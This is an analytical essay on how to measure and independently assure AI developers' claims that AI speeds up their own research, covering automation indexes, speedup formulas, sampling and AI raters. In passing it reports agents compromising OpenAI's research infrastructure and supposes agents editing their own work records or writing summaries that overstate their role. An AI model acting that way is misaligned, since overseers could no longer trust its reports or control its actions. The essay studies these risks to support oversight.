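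The 52-fold figure measures how much faster a program runs, not how much faster research gets done. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same kind of task, which is to make training code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Anthropic advises readers to look at how the models compare with each other and with the human, rather than at the multiple.

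Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model and its tests, comes closer to stating an overall research speedup. It estimated a speedup of at least 1.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) That minimum doesn't settle whether research is moving twice as fast. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of that kind, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

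### How Anthropic builds its automation index

The index measures automation share, the fraction of research work that AI carries out or leads. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Mint and Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describe the main levels:

- **AL0:** AI has no part in the work.
- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
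- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, works out what to do, builds and tests a solution, and deploys it with no human involved.

AL1 and AL2 cover smaller contributions. Anthropic gathers internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and uses its own models to rate the research tasks they describe. In August, 26% of the work was rated AL4 and more than 90% was rated AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3 ("collaborates").

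The rating depends heavily on the records. An agent logs everything it does, while a researcher who solves a problem on a walk may record only the solution, so a rater working from documents could give AI too much credit. The rater could also give AI too little credit if staff write up a project as their own and don't mention how much Claude did.

A share also needs a rule for weighting tasks. Suppose a team finishes eight one-hour tasks led by AI and two 20-hour tasks led by people. AI led 80% of the tasks but only 8 of the 48 hours, or 17%. Weighting by volume of text would give another answer. When OpenAI classified its agents' output by tokens, the small chunks of text that models produce, high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction, even though a one-line decision to abandon a project can matter more than thousands of lines of code.

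Anthropic's model is also rating work done by Anthropic's models, much as the contractor's safety manager at the Tennessee plants classified the injuries that determined his employer's bonus. The ratings may still be accurate. Campbell reports in *Anthropic Says Claude 'Leads' 26 Percent Of Its AI R&D Work* (2026) that Anthropic thinks any developer could reproduce the index with its own data and have third parties validate it. Anthropic also plans to have embedded evaluators monitor such metrics.

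### From a share of work to a speedup

A company can automate a quarter of its research and speed it up only slightly. Suppose that a share *s* of the time a project would have taken without AI becomes *k* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes faster by:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With *s* = 0.26 and *k* = 10, the project takes 0.74 + 0.026 = 0.766 of its former time, so the speedup is about 1.3. Making that 26% instantaneous would raise the speedup only to 1/0.74, or 1.35. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports reaching this limit because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

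The 1.3 is an illustration, not an estimate for Anthropic. "Leads" describes who does the work but doesn't give a value for *k*. An agent that needs three attempts and an hour of supervision might be no faster than a person. The other 74% of the work has also changed, since AI collaborates on most of it. If the formula covered all the work at AL3 or above, with *s* at 0.9, the speedup would be 1.8 for *k* = 2 and 5.3 for *k* = 10, and the index gives no basis for narrowing that range.

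The formula also uses the share of time that the tasks sped up by AI would have taken without it, but records show how time is spent now. If tasks that AI has made 10 times faster take 26% of working time today, then work that now takes 1 unit of time would have taken 3.34 units without AI (2.6 for those tasks and 0.74 for the rest), a speedup of about 3.3. The speedup would be only about 1.3 if the 26% were the tasks' share of the time without AI.

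Even 3.3 would be too high if much of the faster work had little value. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic offers this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so AI did not save the company four years. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog objects to "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

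Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because experiments still need computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times what it had observed, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets as researchers working about 40 times faster. The post disputes this estimate, and its own guess is that working about 5 times faster would be enough.

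If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' speed, each of these guesses implies a different power:

progress speedup = (labour speedup)^a, where a = ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43 or a = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

A labour speedup of 4 would then make progress about 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess and about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's. The power law is a simplification, but it shows how much the estimate of progress depends on the conversion from labour speedup. A developer that publishes a speedup should say whether it applies to a task, to researchers' output or to AI progress as a whole.

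### The published claims against the five tests

The number of merged lines of code is good evidence of how much code was merged, but not necessarily of how much research sped up. The table shows how well each figure works as a measure of research speedup, using the five tests that assurers apply to criteria.

| Claim | Relevance | Completeness | Reliability | Neutrality | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
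| 8 times the code | Weak | Fails | Passes once the baseline is fixed | Weak | Passes |
| Over 80% of code | Weak | Fails | Weak | Passes | Weak |
| 4 times the output | Passes | Weak | Fails | Weak | Passes |
| 52 times on one task | Fails | Fails | Passes | Weak | Weak |
| Claude leads 26% | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Research intern | Weak | Fails | Fails | Weak | Weak |
| 46% of short tasks | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Passes |

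The most reliable figures tend to be the least relevant. Anyone with access could count lines of code or time a program and get nearly the same answer, but neither measures how fast research is going. In the staff poll, people estimated almost the right quantity, which was how much they produced compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. But each person decided what counted as output, and METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, points out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that people are hard to calibrate on such questions.

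OpenAI's definition of a research intern fails on reliability because it has no pass mark. It requires a system that "can carry out" well-defined tasks but doesn't specify how many, how often or with how much help. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. In its November update, it reported that agents completed 35% of tasks of that length on their own. Two assessors could both apply the definition correctly and still disagree about whether that rate meets it.

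Leaving out unclear cases makes a reported metric less complete. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether sessions had succeeded, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes from its September success rates. Suppose 40 of 100 sessions succeed, 47 fail and 13 are unclear. The published rate would be 40/87, or 46%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%. The number of unclear sessions would be easy to report alongside the rate.

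A metric is less neutral when the choice of cases affects the result. Anthropic tested whether Claude could suggest a better next step than a researcher had taken, using 129 moments where it knew the researcher's choice could be improved. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic disclosed both results but put the second in a footnote. Success rates on delegated tasks have a similar weakness, because staff choose what to delegate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November update, relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave agents as models improved.

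A developer may also want to overstate or understate its speedup. A high figure impresses investors and recruits but might trigger a safety precaution, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Unlike in the Tennessee case, an assurer would have to look for both exaggeration and understatement, and find out which decisions depend on the figure that year.

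On understandability, the automation index has already confused some readers. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90%. The 90% already includes the 26%, but "also" makes them sound like separate shares, which would add up to more than 100%.

### Draft criteria for a research speedup

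None of the published figures comes with enough rules for two competent people to calculate a research speedup and get similar results. The draft below covers the choices needed before an assurer could accept the work.

| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Output unit | State whether the speedup applies to tasks, researchers' output or AI progress. Name the measure, and fix it before the period starts. |
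| Quality | Hold work done with AI to the same acceptance standard as work done without it. Deduct work that staff reverse or redo within 90 days. |
| Boundary | Include all research the company controls, by staff, contractors and subsidiaries, and all models, released or not. List any exclusions. |
| Baseline | Compare with the same people pursuing the same research goals in the same period, either with no AI tools or with the tools of a named date. |
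| Compute | Hold total research compute equal, including the compute that runs the agents. |
| Period | Cover at least six months. Publish the range of uncertainty and the number of projects or models behind the figure. |
| Restating | Recalculate earlier figures after an acquisition, a change of method or rater, or an error that changes the gain by more than a tenth. |

### Choosing the output and its quality

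Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking AI's part in AI research. None is a research speedup, but several could form part of one. Their measure of compute efficiency is a promising output unit for AI progress. It tracks how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same test score, so efficiency doubles when the compute needed falls by half.

The criteria would have to specify how to convert efficiency gains into a speedup. Suppose efficiency would have tripled in a year without AI and instead rose ninefold. A ninefold rise is two triplings, or two years of progress in one, so the speedup is 2, the ratio of the logarithms (ln 9 / ln 3). A company that divided 9 by 3 would report a speedup of 3, overstating it by half even if all its measurements were correct.

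Chan and colleagues caution that efficiency gains may come from better data or larger training runs as well as from better algorithms. Measuring these gains properly may require a company to train extra models that it will never use. A test can also become too easy to measure further progress.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes another unit, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Lower is better. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since gone below 0.8. An assurer could recalculate this from the model and the test text. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and varies with the training data and the tokenizer, the software that splits text into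 tokens. Perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so on its own it would have suggested that OpenAI's research had made almost no progress, even though the company had developed reasoning models in between.

An index of many tests covers more than a single test does. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The Russian report gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 1.17, but this isn't a research speedup, because the periods and models differ and OpenAI's compute also grew.

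Measures of activity are easier to collect but less informative. OpenAI counts an agent-workday for every eight hours that an agent runs, and the number per researcher per day rose from 0.5 to 5.7. An agent stuck in a loop for eight hours would add as much to this count as one that found an important bug in that time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that higher activity doesn't by itself establish faster scientific progress.

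To measure quality, Chan and colleagues suggest tracking defects in a random sample of AI-generated outputs, including how severe each defect was and when someone found it. They expect this to be easier for code than for research papers, where reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect. The draft's 90-day rule covers only the simpler cases, such as a faulty program that staff had to replace. It would miss a misleading experimental result that nobody questioned for a year.

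### The boundary of the organisation

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is a good model for setting the boundary. A company can count emissions by ownership or by control, but it has to apply that choice to the whole organisation, so it can't count a clean plant by ownership and a dirty one by control. The company also reports direct emissions separately from those caused by the energy it buys and those elsewhere in its supply chain. Moving a dirty process to a supplier therefore shouldn't hide the emissions.

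A developer could create a similar illusion by moving work outside its reporting boundary. Suppose employees and contractors both build training environments and test models. If the company moves slow manual work from employees to contractors and reports output per employee, that figure will rise even if AI has changed nothing. The draft counts everyone whose research the company controls, and a separate line could cover research it buys from firms it doesn't control.

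The definition of a researcher needs the same care. OpenAI uses the word for anyone in its research organisation, including some people who manage projects or build infrastructure. That is reasonable if the company uses the definition consistently, but a speedup averaged over this group can't be compared with one for only the scientists who design experiments.

The boundary should also include models the company hasn't released. Developers use these models for their own research, so a figure based only on public releases would lag behind the actual speedup inside the company. thezvi reports that including more of Anthropic's internal models raised an estimate of its acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

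### The baseline and compute

A carbon footprint and a research speedup need different baselines. A cement maker compares this year's emissions with those of a past base year, and it can measure both. A research speedup compares what happened with a counterfactual for the same period, which nobody can measure. A past year can help estimate the counterfactual but can't replace it, because staff, compute and the difficulty of the remaining problems change.

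METR's recent investigation of Anthropic shows the difference. In thezvi's account, METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If AI caused 60% of the acceleration, progress without the extra help from AI would have run at 1.4 times the earlier rate, and the speedup would be 2/1.4, or about 1.4. Anthropic's staff already used AI tools during the earlier period, so the speedup compared with having no AI at all would be larger.

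Developers have used several baselines. Anthropic asked staff to imagine having no AI models. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, compares researchers with their own 2024 baseline. A no-AI baseline is simpler to describe, but it will become harder to imagine as more staff have never worked without AI. A dated baseline stays fixed, provided the company keeps a list of the tools staff had then and how they used them.

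Compute needs its own rule because agents now use so much of it. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of compute a day in October, or about $550,000 over a year of 230 working days. The actual cost to OpenAI is presumably lower, but without agents the company could have used that compute for more experiments. Holding total compute equal accounts for this lost opportunity, whereas assuming the compute would sit idle without agents favours AI. A company could publish both figures if it labelled them clearly.

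OpenAI's count of experiments has a related problem. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company notes that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025. Chan and colleagues' proposed breakdown of compute by activity would let an assurer separate the effect of the added compute from any speedup due to AI. They rate the breakdown as fairly feasible, since companies already track compute closely, but highly sensitive. A developer might therefore show it only to the assurer.

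OpenAI's staff survey gives a cruder estimate of the effect of agents. It asked respondents what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of team headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of team compute. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents multiply each person's labour by 100/60, or about 1.7. The compute answer implies a factor of 100/70, or about 1.4. Both estimates depend on opinion, but respondents had to value the agents in units a company can count.

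### The period and restated figures

A short period would make the figure too noisy. At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's index rises by 3.5 points in a quarter, while its 90% confidence interval for a single model, OpenAI's o1, is 2.8 points wide, so much of an apparent change in speed over three months could be measurement error. Interruptions can also affect the figure. OpenAI shut down part of its training system on July 20 after agents compromised its research infrastructure, and training compute fell sharply. A company reporting a speedup should include such weeks and explain them, because a developer allowed to leave out bad weeks would usually find some to leave out.

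The Protocol also has useful rules for restating past emissions. A company chooses a base year with verifiable data and explains its choice. It recalculates that year's emissions after a significant acquisition, sale, change of method or error, but not merely because the business has grown. If a cement maker's base-year emissions were 2.5 million tonnes and it buys a plant that emitted 0.4 million that year, the base-year figure becomes 2.9 million. Without the change, the purchase would look like a rise in emissions.

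Research figures need one rule that emissions figures don't. When a developer replaces the model that rates its work, it should have the new model rate the old records as well, and publish both results for at least one period. The new model may rate the same records differently, so a jump from 26% to 35% might come partly from the change of model.

The threshold for restating a speedup should apply to the gain, not the whole multiple. A speedup of 1 means AI has made no difference, so a 5% error in a speedup of 1.30 is 0.065, more than a fifth of the claimed gain of 0.30. An assurer who applied the usual 5% starting point to the whole multiple could accept a figure that badly misled readers.

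A hypothetical developer that followed the draft might publish this: "From January to June 2027, AI tools made our researchers' output 1.4 times (range 1.1 to 1.9) what it would have been without them, with total compute held equal, based on 60 projects across all research we control." An assurer could find a misstatement in that sentence, for example if it found that the company had left out 15 projects that staff abandoned after their agents failed.

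## Testing a claimed research speedup

Suppose a developer claims that AI led 26% of its research work in August. The percentage matches Anthropic's, but the rest of the example is invented. The developer divided the month's research into 40,000 items, drawn from code changes, agent logs and staff messages, and had its own AI model rate each one. The model labelled 10,400 items "AI leads", meaning that AI completed most of the task while a person supervised. The developer has written suitable criteria and hired an assurer, who sets materiality at 5% of the figure, or 1.3 percentage points. The assurer will therefore accept a true share from 24.7% to 27.3%.

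A share like this is easier to test than a speedup, and most of the work of testing it also applies to testing a speedup. ISAE 3000 would govern the engagement, but the assurer could also use the more detailed steps in ISSA 5000.

### Reasons to overstate and understate

The assurer first determines whether the developer would benefit more from reporting a high speedup, which impresses investors, or a low one, which may keep it below a safety threshold.

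In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate its research speedup. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company planned to list its shares in November, in what could be the largest stock offering ever. But its safety policy contains a threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one indicator implied 1.97.

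METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. That doesn't mean anyone lowered the figure on purpose, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But when the estimate is 1.97 and the threshold is 2, an error of 1.5% can change whether a developer has crossed it, and nobody can measure research progress that precisely. In such a case, an assurer should object to the claim "below 2" and ask for a range.

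Companies may also withhold information for competitive reasons. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give others a roadmap for going faster. This concern gives a company a reason to omit details rather than report a lower number, but omissions can also mislead readers.

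For limited assurance, the assurer can consider where the 26% figure as a whole might be wrong. For reasonable assurance, the assurer considers separately whether each item was real research, whether it took place in August, whether the model rated it correctly, and whether any items are missing. The developer's incentives then determine where to test hardest. If the developer is about to raise money, the main concern is items wrongly labelled "AI leads", but if it is close to a safety threshold, AI-led work missing from the index is the greater concern.

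### Tracing the records and testing who can change them

The assurer traces the figure by picking some of the "AI leads" items and following them back to the original records, such as the agent's log, the code it changed and the message in which a researcher assigned the task. This shows whether the work happened and whether the developer counted it twice. Under limited assurance, the assurer might follow ten items from log to total and ask staff about anything odd. Reasonable assurance needs a sample large enough to support a conclusion about all the items. The assurer should also extract the logs directly from the system that created them, because the team that compiled the index could have edited its copies.

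Agents leave fuller records than people do, so the assurer needs other evidence of the researchers' work, such as calendars, notebooks and interviews. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups build time-tracking software for researchers, which would give later assurers more reliable evidence than researchers' memories.

The assurer then finds out who can change the records, the rule for dividing work into items, and the rating model's instructions. If an employee changed "AI completed most of the task" to "AI completed much of the task" in those instructions, the model might relabel thousands of items without causing an error in any spreadsheet.

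Under limited assurance, the assurer can ask who has permission to make such changes and who approves them. Under reasonable assurance, the assurer would also inspect the permission lists and change history, and confirm that someone reviewed each change to the instructions. An assurer can hardly avoid testing controls this thoroughly, because deleted records can't be sampled.

The permission lists should include AI agents as well as staff. An agent that can edit the records of its own work might raise or lower the share without any employee intending it. Chan and colleagues propose lists of AI permissions as one of their metrics and consider them among the easiest for a company to start with.

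### Missing items, dates and arithmetic

To find missing items, the assurer needs a list that the index team did not compile, like the clinic log in the injury example. Computing records are a good candidate because every agent uses computing power.

Suppose these records show 2,000 AI-led tasks on a platform that the index left out. Adding them raises the share to 12,400 out of 42,000, or 29.5%. If the index instead missed 3,000 tasks that researchers completed in meetings and notebooks, the share falls to 10,400 out of 43,000, or 24.2%. Either omission would be material by itself.

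Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An assurer would want to know how many were working on the other platforms, and whether the index covers them.

Assurers also test cut-off, which is whether the developer put each item in the right period. Cut-off errors matter more than usual when AI use is rising quickly. If 2,000 of the 40,000 items counted for August belonged to September, when the share was 35%, the true August share was 25.5%. That error is too small to be material alone, but the assurer adds it to the others. The criteria also need a rule for a project that ran from July to September, such as splitting it according to the hours worked each month.

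For limited assurance, the assurer can read the cut-off rule, ask how the developer collected its items, and look for an unexplained jump in items at the end of the month. For reasonable assurance, the assurer would match a sample of computing records to the index and check the items dated within a few days of the start or end of August.

Recalculation takes so little work that the assurer can do it in full at either depth. Dividing 10,400 by 40,000 is trivial, but a real index may have weights, filters and duplicates, so the assurer should rebuild the total from the individual ratings using its own code.

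The assurer can also compare the share with related figures, such as the amount of code that staff merge. Thomas Kwa has modelled what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies for research. A commenter on his post considers researchers who used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and assumes that this work has to keep pace with the code. If no code is wasted, Amdahl's law means that output could at most double. An eightfold rise would therefore mean either that AI had also sped up much of the other work, or that much of the new code contributed little to research. For limited assurance, the assurer could ask management which explanation applies, but reasonable assurance would require evidence for the answer.

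### Re-rating a sample of items

None of these steps tests whether the model's labels are right. To test that, the assurer hires experts in AI research to rate 400 items, 200 that the model labelled "AI leads" and 200 that it didn't. The assurer mixes the two groups and hides the labels so that the experts can't simply agree with the model.

The experts decide that 30 of the 200 "AI leads" labels are wrong, or 15%. In the other group, they find 4 items that should have had the label, or 2%. The first group makes up 26% of all items and the second 74%, so:

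corrected share = 0.26 × 0.85 + 0.74 × 0.02 = 0.221 + 0.0148 = 23.6%

A different 400 items would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error, which measures this variation, combines the uncertainty from the two groups:

standard error = √(0.26² × 0.85 × 0.15/200 + 0.74² × 0.02 × 0.98/200) ≈ 0.98 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 21.7% to 25.5%. The corrected share is below the 24.7% floor, but the interval includes values above it, so the assurer needs more evidence to decide whether the misstatement is material. The table shows the effect of re-rating four times as many items, assuming the experts find errors at the same rates.

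| Items re-rated in each group | Wrong "AI leads" labels | Missed "AI leads" items | Corrected share | 95% interval | Misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 4 | 23.6% | 21.7% to 25.5% | Inconclusive |
| 800 | 120 | 16 | 23.6% | 22.6% to 24.5% | Material |

With 800 items in each group, the whole interval is below the floor, so the developer has to correct its figure or accept a modified conclusion.

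The 4 missed items contribute slightly more than half of the uncertainty because they represent a group nearly three times the size of the other group. An assurer who re-rated only the "AI leads" items would have put the share at 22.1%. The simple formula is also rough when errors are this rare. Combining Wilson intervals, which are better suited to small counts, gives about 21.9% to 26.1% for the smaller sample, so the published 26% remains possible. For the larger sample, the upper limit is about 24.67%, only just below the floor. A careful assurer would want a few hundred more items before issuing an adverse conclusion on that basis.

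An assurer giving limited assurance might re-rate only 20 items from each group. If 15% of the "AI leads" labels are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong label, and finding one would require the assurer to investigate further. But a sample of 20 from the other group has a 67% chance of including no items that the model missed. A sample this small is therefore much more likely to reveal an overstatement than an understatement.

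### If the items or the experts are unequal

The calculation weights every item equally and assumes the experts are always right. Suppose instead that the index weights items by hours and the wrong labels tend to fall on long projects, where it is harder to tell who led. Wrong labels might then cover 25% of the "AI leads" hours but only 15% of the items. If the error rate in the other group stays at 2%, the corrected share is 0.26 × 0.75 + 0.74 × 0.02, or 21.0%. In that case, the assurer should select items in proportion to their hours, much as financial auditors sometimes give each dollar in an account an equal chance of selection.

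Mistakes by the experts are more dangerous because they can reverse the result. If the experts are too strict and reject one in ten items that AI really led, their 23.6% is nine tenths of the true share. The true share would then be 26.2%, and the developer's claim would be right. Re-rating more items would only make the assurer more confident in the wrong answer.

The assurer can reduce this risk by having two experts rate each item independently and a third settle disagreements. If the first two often disagree, the definition of "leads" may be too loose to apply consistently, and the criteria fail the reliability test.

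Errors may also cluster by project, since a model that misreads one item is likely to misread others from the same project. With ten items from each project and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the intervals are about 1.4 times as wide. The larger sample would then give an interval of roughly 22.3% to 24.9%, which is again inconclusive. Sampling more projects, with fewer items from each, avoids most of this problem.

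### When an AI model rates its own work

The hypothetical developer used its own model as the rater, as Anthropic does. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

One concern is that a language model may favour its own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that language models tended to score their own summaries above those of people and other models, even where human judges considered them equal. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. Judging who led a task is different from judging a summary, so the bias may not be the same size, but an assurer has good reason to check for it.

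Anthropic also uses Claude as a judge in other published measurements. In one, Claude judges whether coding sessions succeeded. By that measure, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another, Claude compared the next research steps proposed by Anthropic's models with those its researchers chose. To check this judge for bias, Anthropic looked at moments where the researcher's choice was already strong and found that the judge seldom preferred the model's suggestion.

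This check is useful because it rules out a judge that always prefers AI, but it wouldn't detect one that favors Claude in close cases. Detecting that bias would require human experts to judge the same moments without knowing which suggestion came from the model.

The evidence may also come from the same source as the rating. Suppose an agent finishes a task and writes a summary that overstates its own role. A rater from the same family of models then reads the summary and labels the item "AI leads". If the experts read only the summary, they will probably agree. They need to see the raw log, including the points where a person corrected the agent.

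A developer can keep using AI raters, and no human team could rate 40,000 items a month at a reasonable cost. The sampling method measures the rater's errors and removes their average effect from the total, so the corrected 23.6% does not depend on trusting the model. But the model's error rates may change with each update, so the assurer has to draw a new sample for each version. A second AI rater from another developer can help identify disputed items, but it may make the same mistakes as the first and can't replace the human sample.

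Under limited assurance, the assurer could read the developer's own tests of its rater and ask who chose the test items. For reasonable assurance, the assurer needs to select a new blind sample.

### Why a speedup is harder to test than a share

Every item in the automation index exists, so an expert can look at the record and decide who led. A speedup compares work that happened with work that didn't:

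speedup = hours the work would have taken without AI / hours it took with AI

The hypothetical claim that followed the draft criteria was a speedup of 1.4, with a range of 1.1 to 1.9, based on 60 projects. Suppose those projects took 30,000 hours, and staff estimate that they would have taken 42,000 hours without AI. The assurer can check the 30,000 hours against timesheets, calendars and computing records, but no record exists for the 42,000 hours.

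If staff overestimated by 20%, the projects would have taken 35,000 hours without AI, and the speedup was about 1.17, which is less than half of the claimed gain. In the share example, a 15% error rate among the "AI leads" labels reduced the figure by only about a tenth, partly because missed items offset some of those errors.

Asking 800 researchers instead of 200 reduces the effect of random differences between them, but if most are too optimistic, their average estimate of the speedup will still be too high. The choice of tasks can also distort the result, since the tasks that staff choose to give AI may show a large speedup while the rest of the work shows none.

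### METR's productivity trials

In a randomised trial, chance determines which tasks a person may use AI on. The tasks done without AI show roughly how long the others would have taken without it, so the estimate doesn't rely on anyone's opinion.

METR ran such a trial in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

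Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. A 20% cut would mean they worked 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but they worked 0.84 times as fast.

METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. It published early results in February 2026.

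| Group | Time per task with AI | 95% interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 times |
| 10 returning programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 times |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 times |

METR considered the later results unreliable and thought they probably understated the benefit. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

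The 2025 slowdown is not evidence that AI slows researchers today, because the models have improved enormously since then. But it still matters to an assurer that skilled people misjudged their own speed, even just after finishing the work. Their reports were too high by a factor of about 1.5. An assurer can't just divide another company's staff estimates by 1.5, because the error may be different for other people, tools and tasks.

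Developers still collect self-reports. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to the same speedup for a company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, question granularity and framing.

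Limited assurance normally allows an assurer to stop after evaluating the estimation method. But an assurer who knows of METR's trial has a specific reason to doubt a speedup estimate based only on staff opinion, and would struggle to defend "nothing has come to our attention" without at least comparing the survey with some measured times.

The best evidence for reasonable assurance would be a randomized trial inside the company. To avoid the refusals that METR ran into, the developer could withhold only the newest tools and let staff use those from the baseline date in its criteria. The assurer would check that tasks were assigned at random, that staff listed them before learning the assignments, and that nobody quietly dropped the slow ones.

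Such a trial would take a lot of work. METR's trial used 246 tasks, and its confidence interval was 37 percentage points wide. Halving that width would take about 1,000 tasks. Chan and colleagues include randomised trials among their metrics but expect them to take significantly more effort than staff surveys. A developer racing its competitors may also refuse to slow down hundreds of its own tasks.

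Even a good trial measures how quickly people finish tasks, not how quickly the company makes progress. An outage of the AI tools allows a rougher comparison, but it lets the assurer see how much research slowed across the company. But staff may postpone work until the tools return, so the assurer should include the days after the outage.

### How assurers handle estimates and forecasts

Sustainability reports already contain many figures that nobody has measured, such as Volkswagen's estimate of carbon dioxide emissions from sources outside the company. An assurer can partly test such an estimate, for example by comparing the assumed driving distance with odometer readings from older cars.

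A forecast, such as a company's estimate that floods will cost it €40 million a year by 2040, needs different treatment because the outcome is not yet known. Under ISAE 3400, the international standard for examining financial forecasts, the assurer normally states that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the assumptions are not a reasonable basis for the forecast, and gives a positive opinion on whether the company prepared the forecast properly from those assumptions. The assurer also warns in the report that actual results are likely to differ from the forecast.

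In both cases, the company's estimate can eventually be checked against what happened, whether that is the distance Volkswagen's customers drove or the flood damage by 2040. A claimed speedup can't be checked this way because it compares a year of research with the same year without AI, which no one can observe.

Forest carbon credits are the closest precedent for testing a claim that depends on what would have happened otherwise. A project's owner sells credits for the trees it saved, and that number depends on how many would have been cut down without the project. Outside auditors review these claims. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West et al., 2023) compared 26 projects in six countries with similar forests that had no project. It found that most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and that the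 others had reduced it by much less than they claimed. The auditors had checked whether projects followed approved methods, but those methods allowed inflated estimates of how much deforestation would have happened without the project.

West and colleagues could expose the inflated claims only because comparable forests existed elsewhere. An AI developer can't be compared with a similar company that works without AI, so an inflated speedup could go unnoticed for much longer.

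### Reasonable assurance on a counterfactual

The record of carbon credits supports the objection that no assurer can give reasonable assurance on a counterfactual. To be highly confident that a figure is right, an assurer needs something to compare it with, and nobody will ever observe the 42,000 hours. On this view, a positive opinion on a speedup would make a guess look like a measurement.

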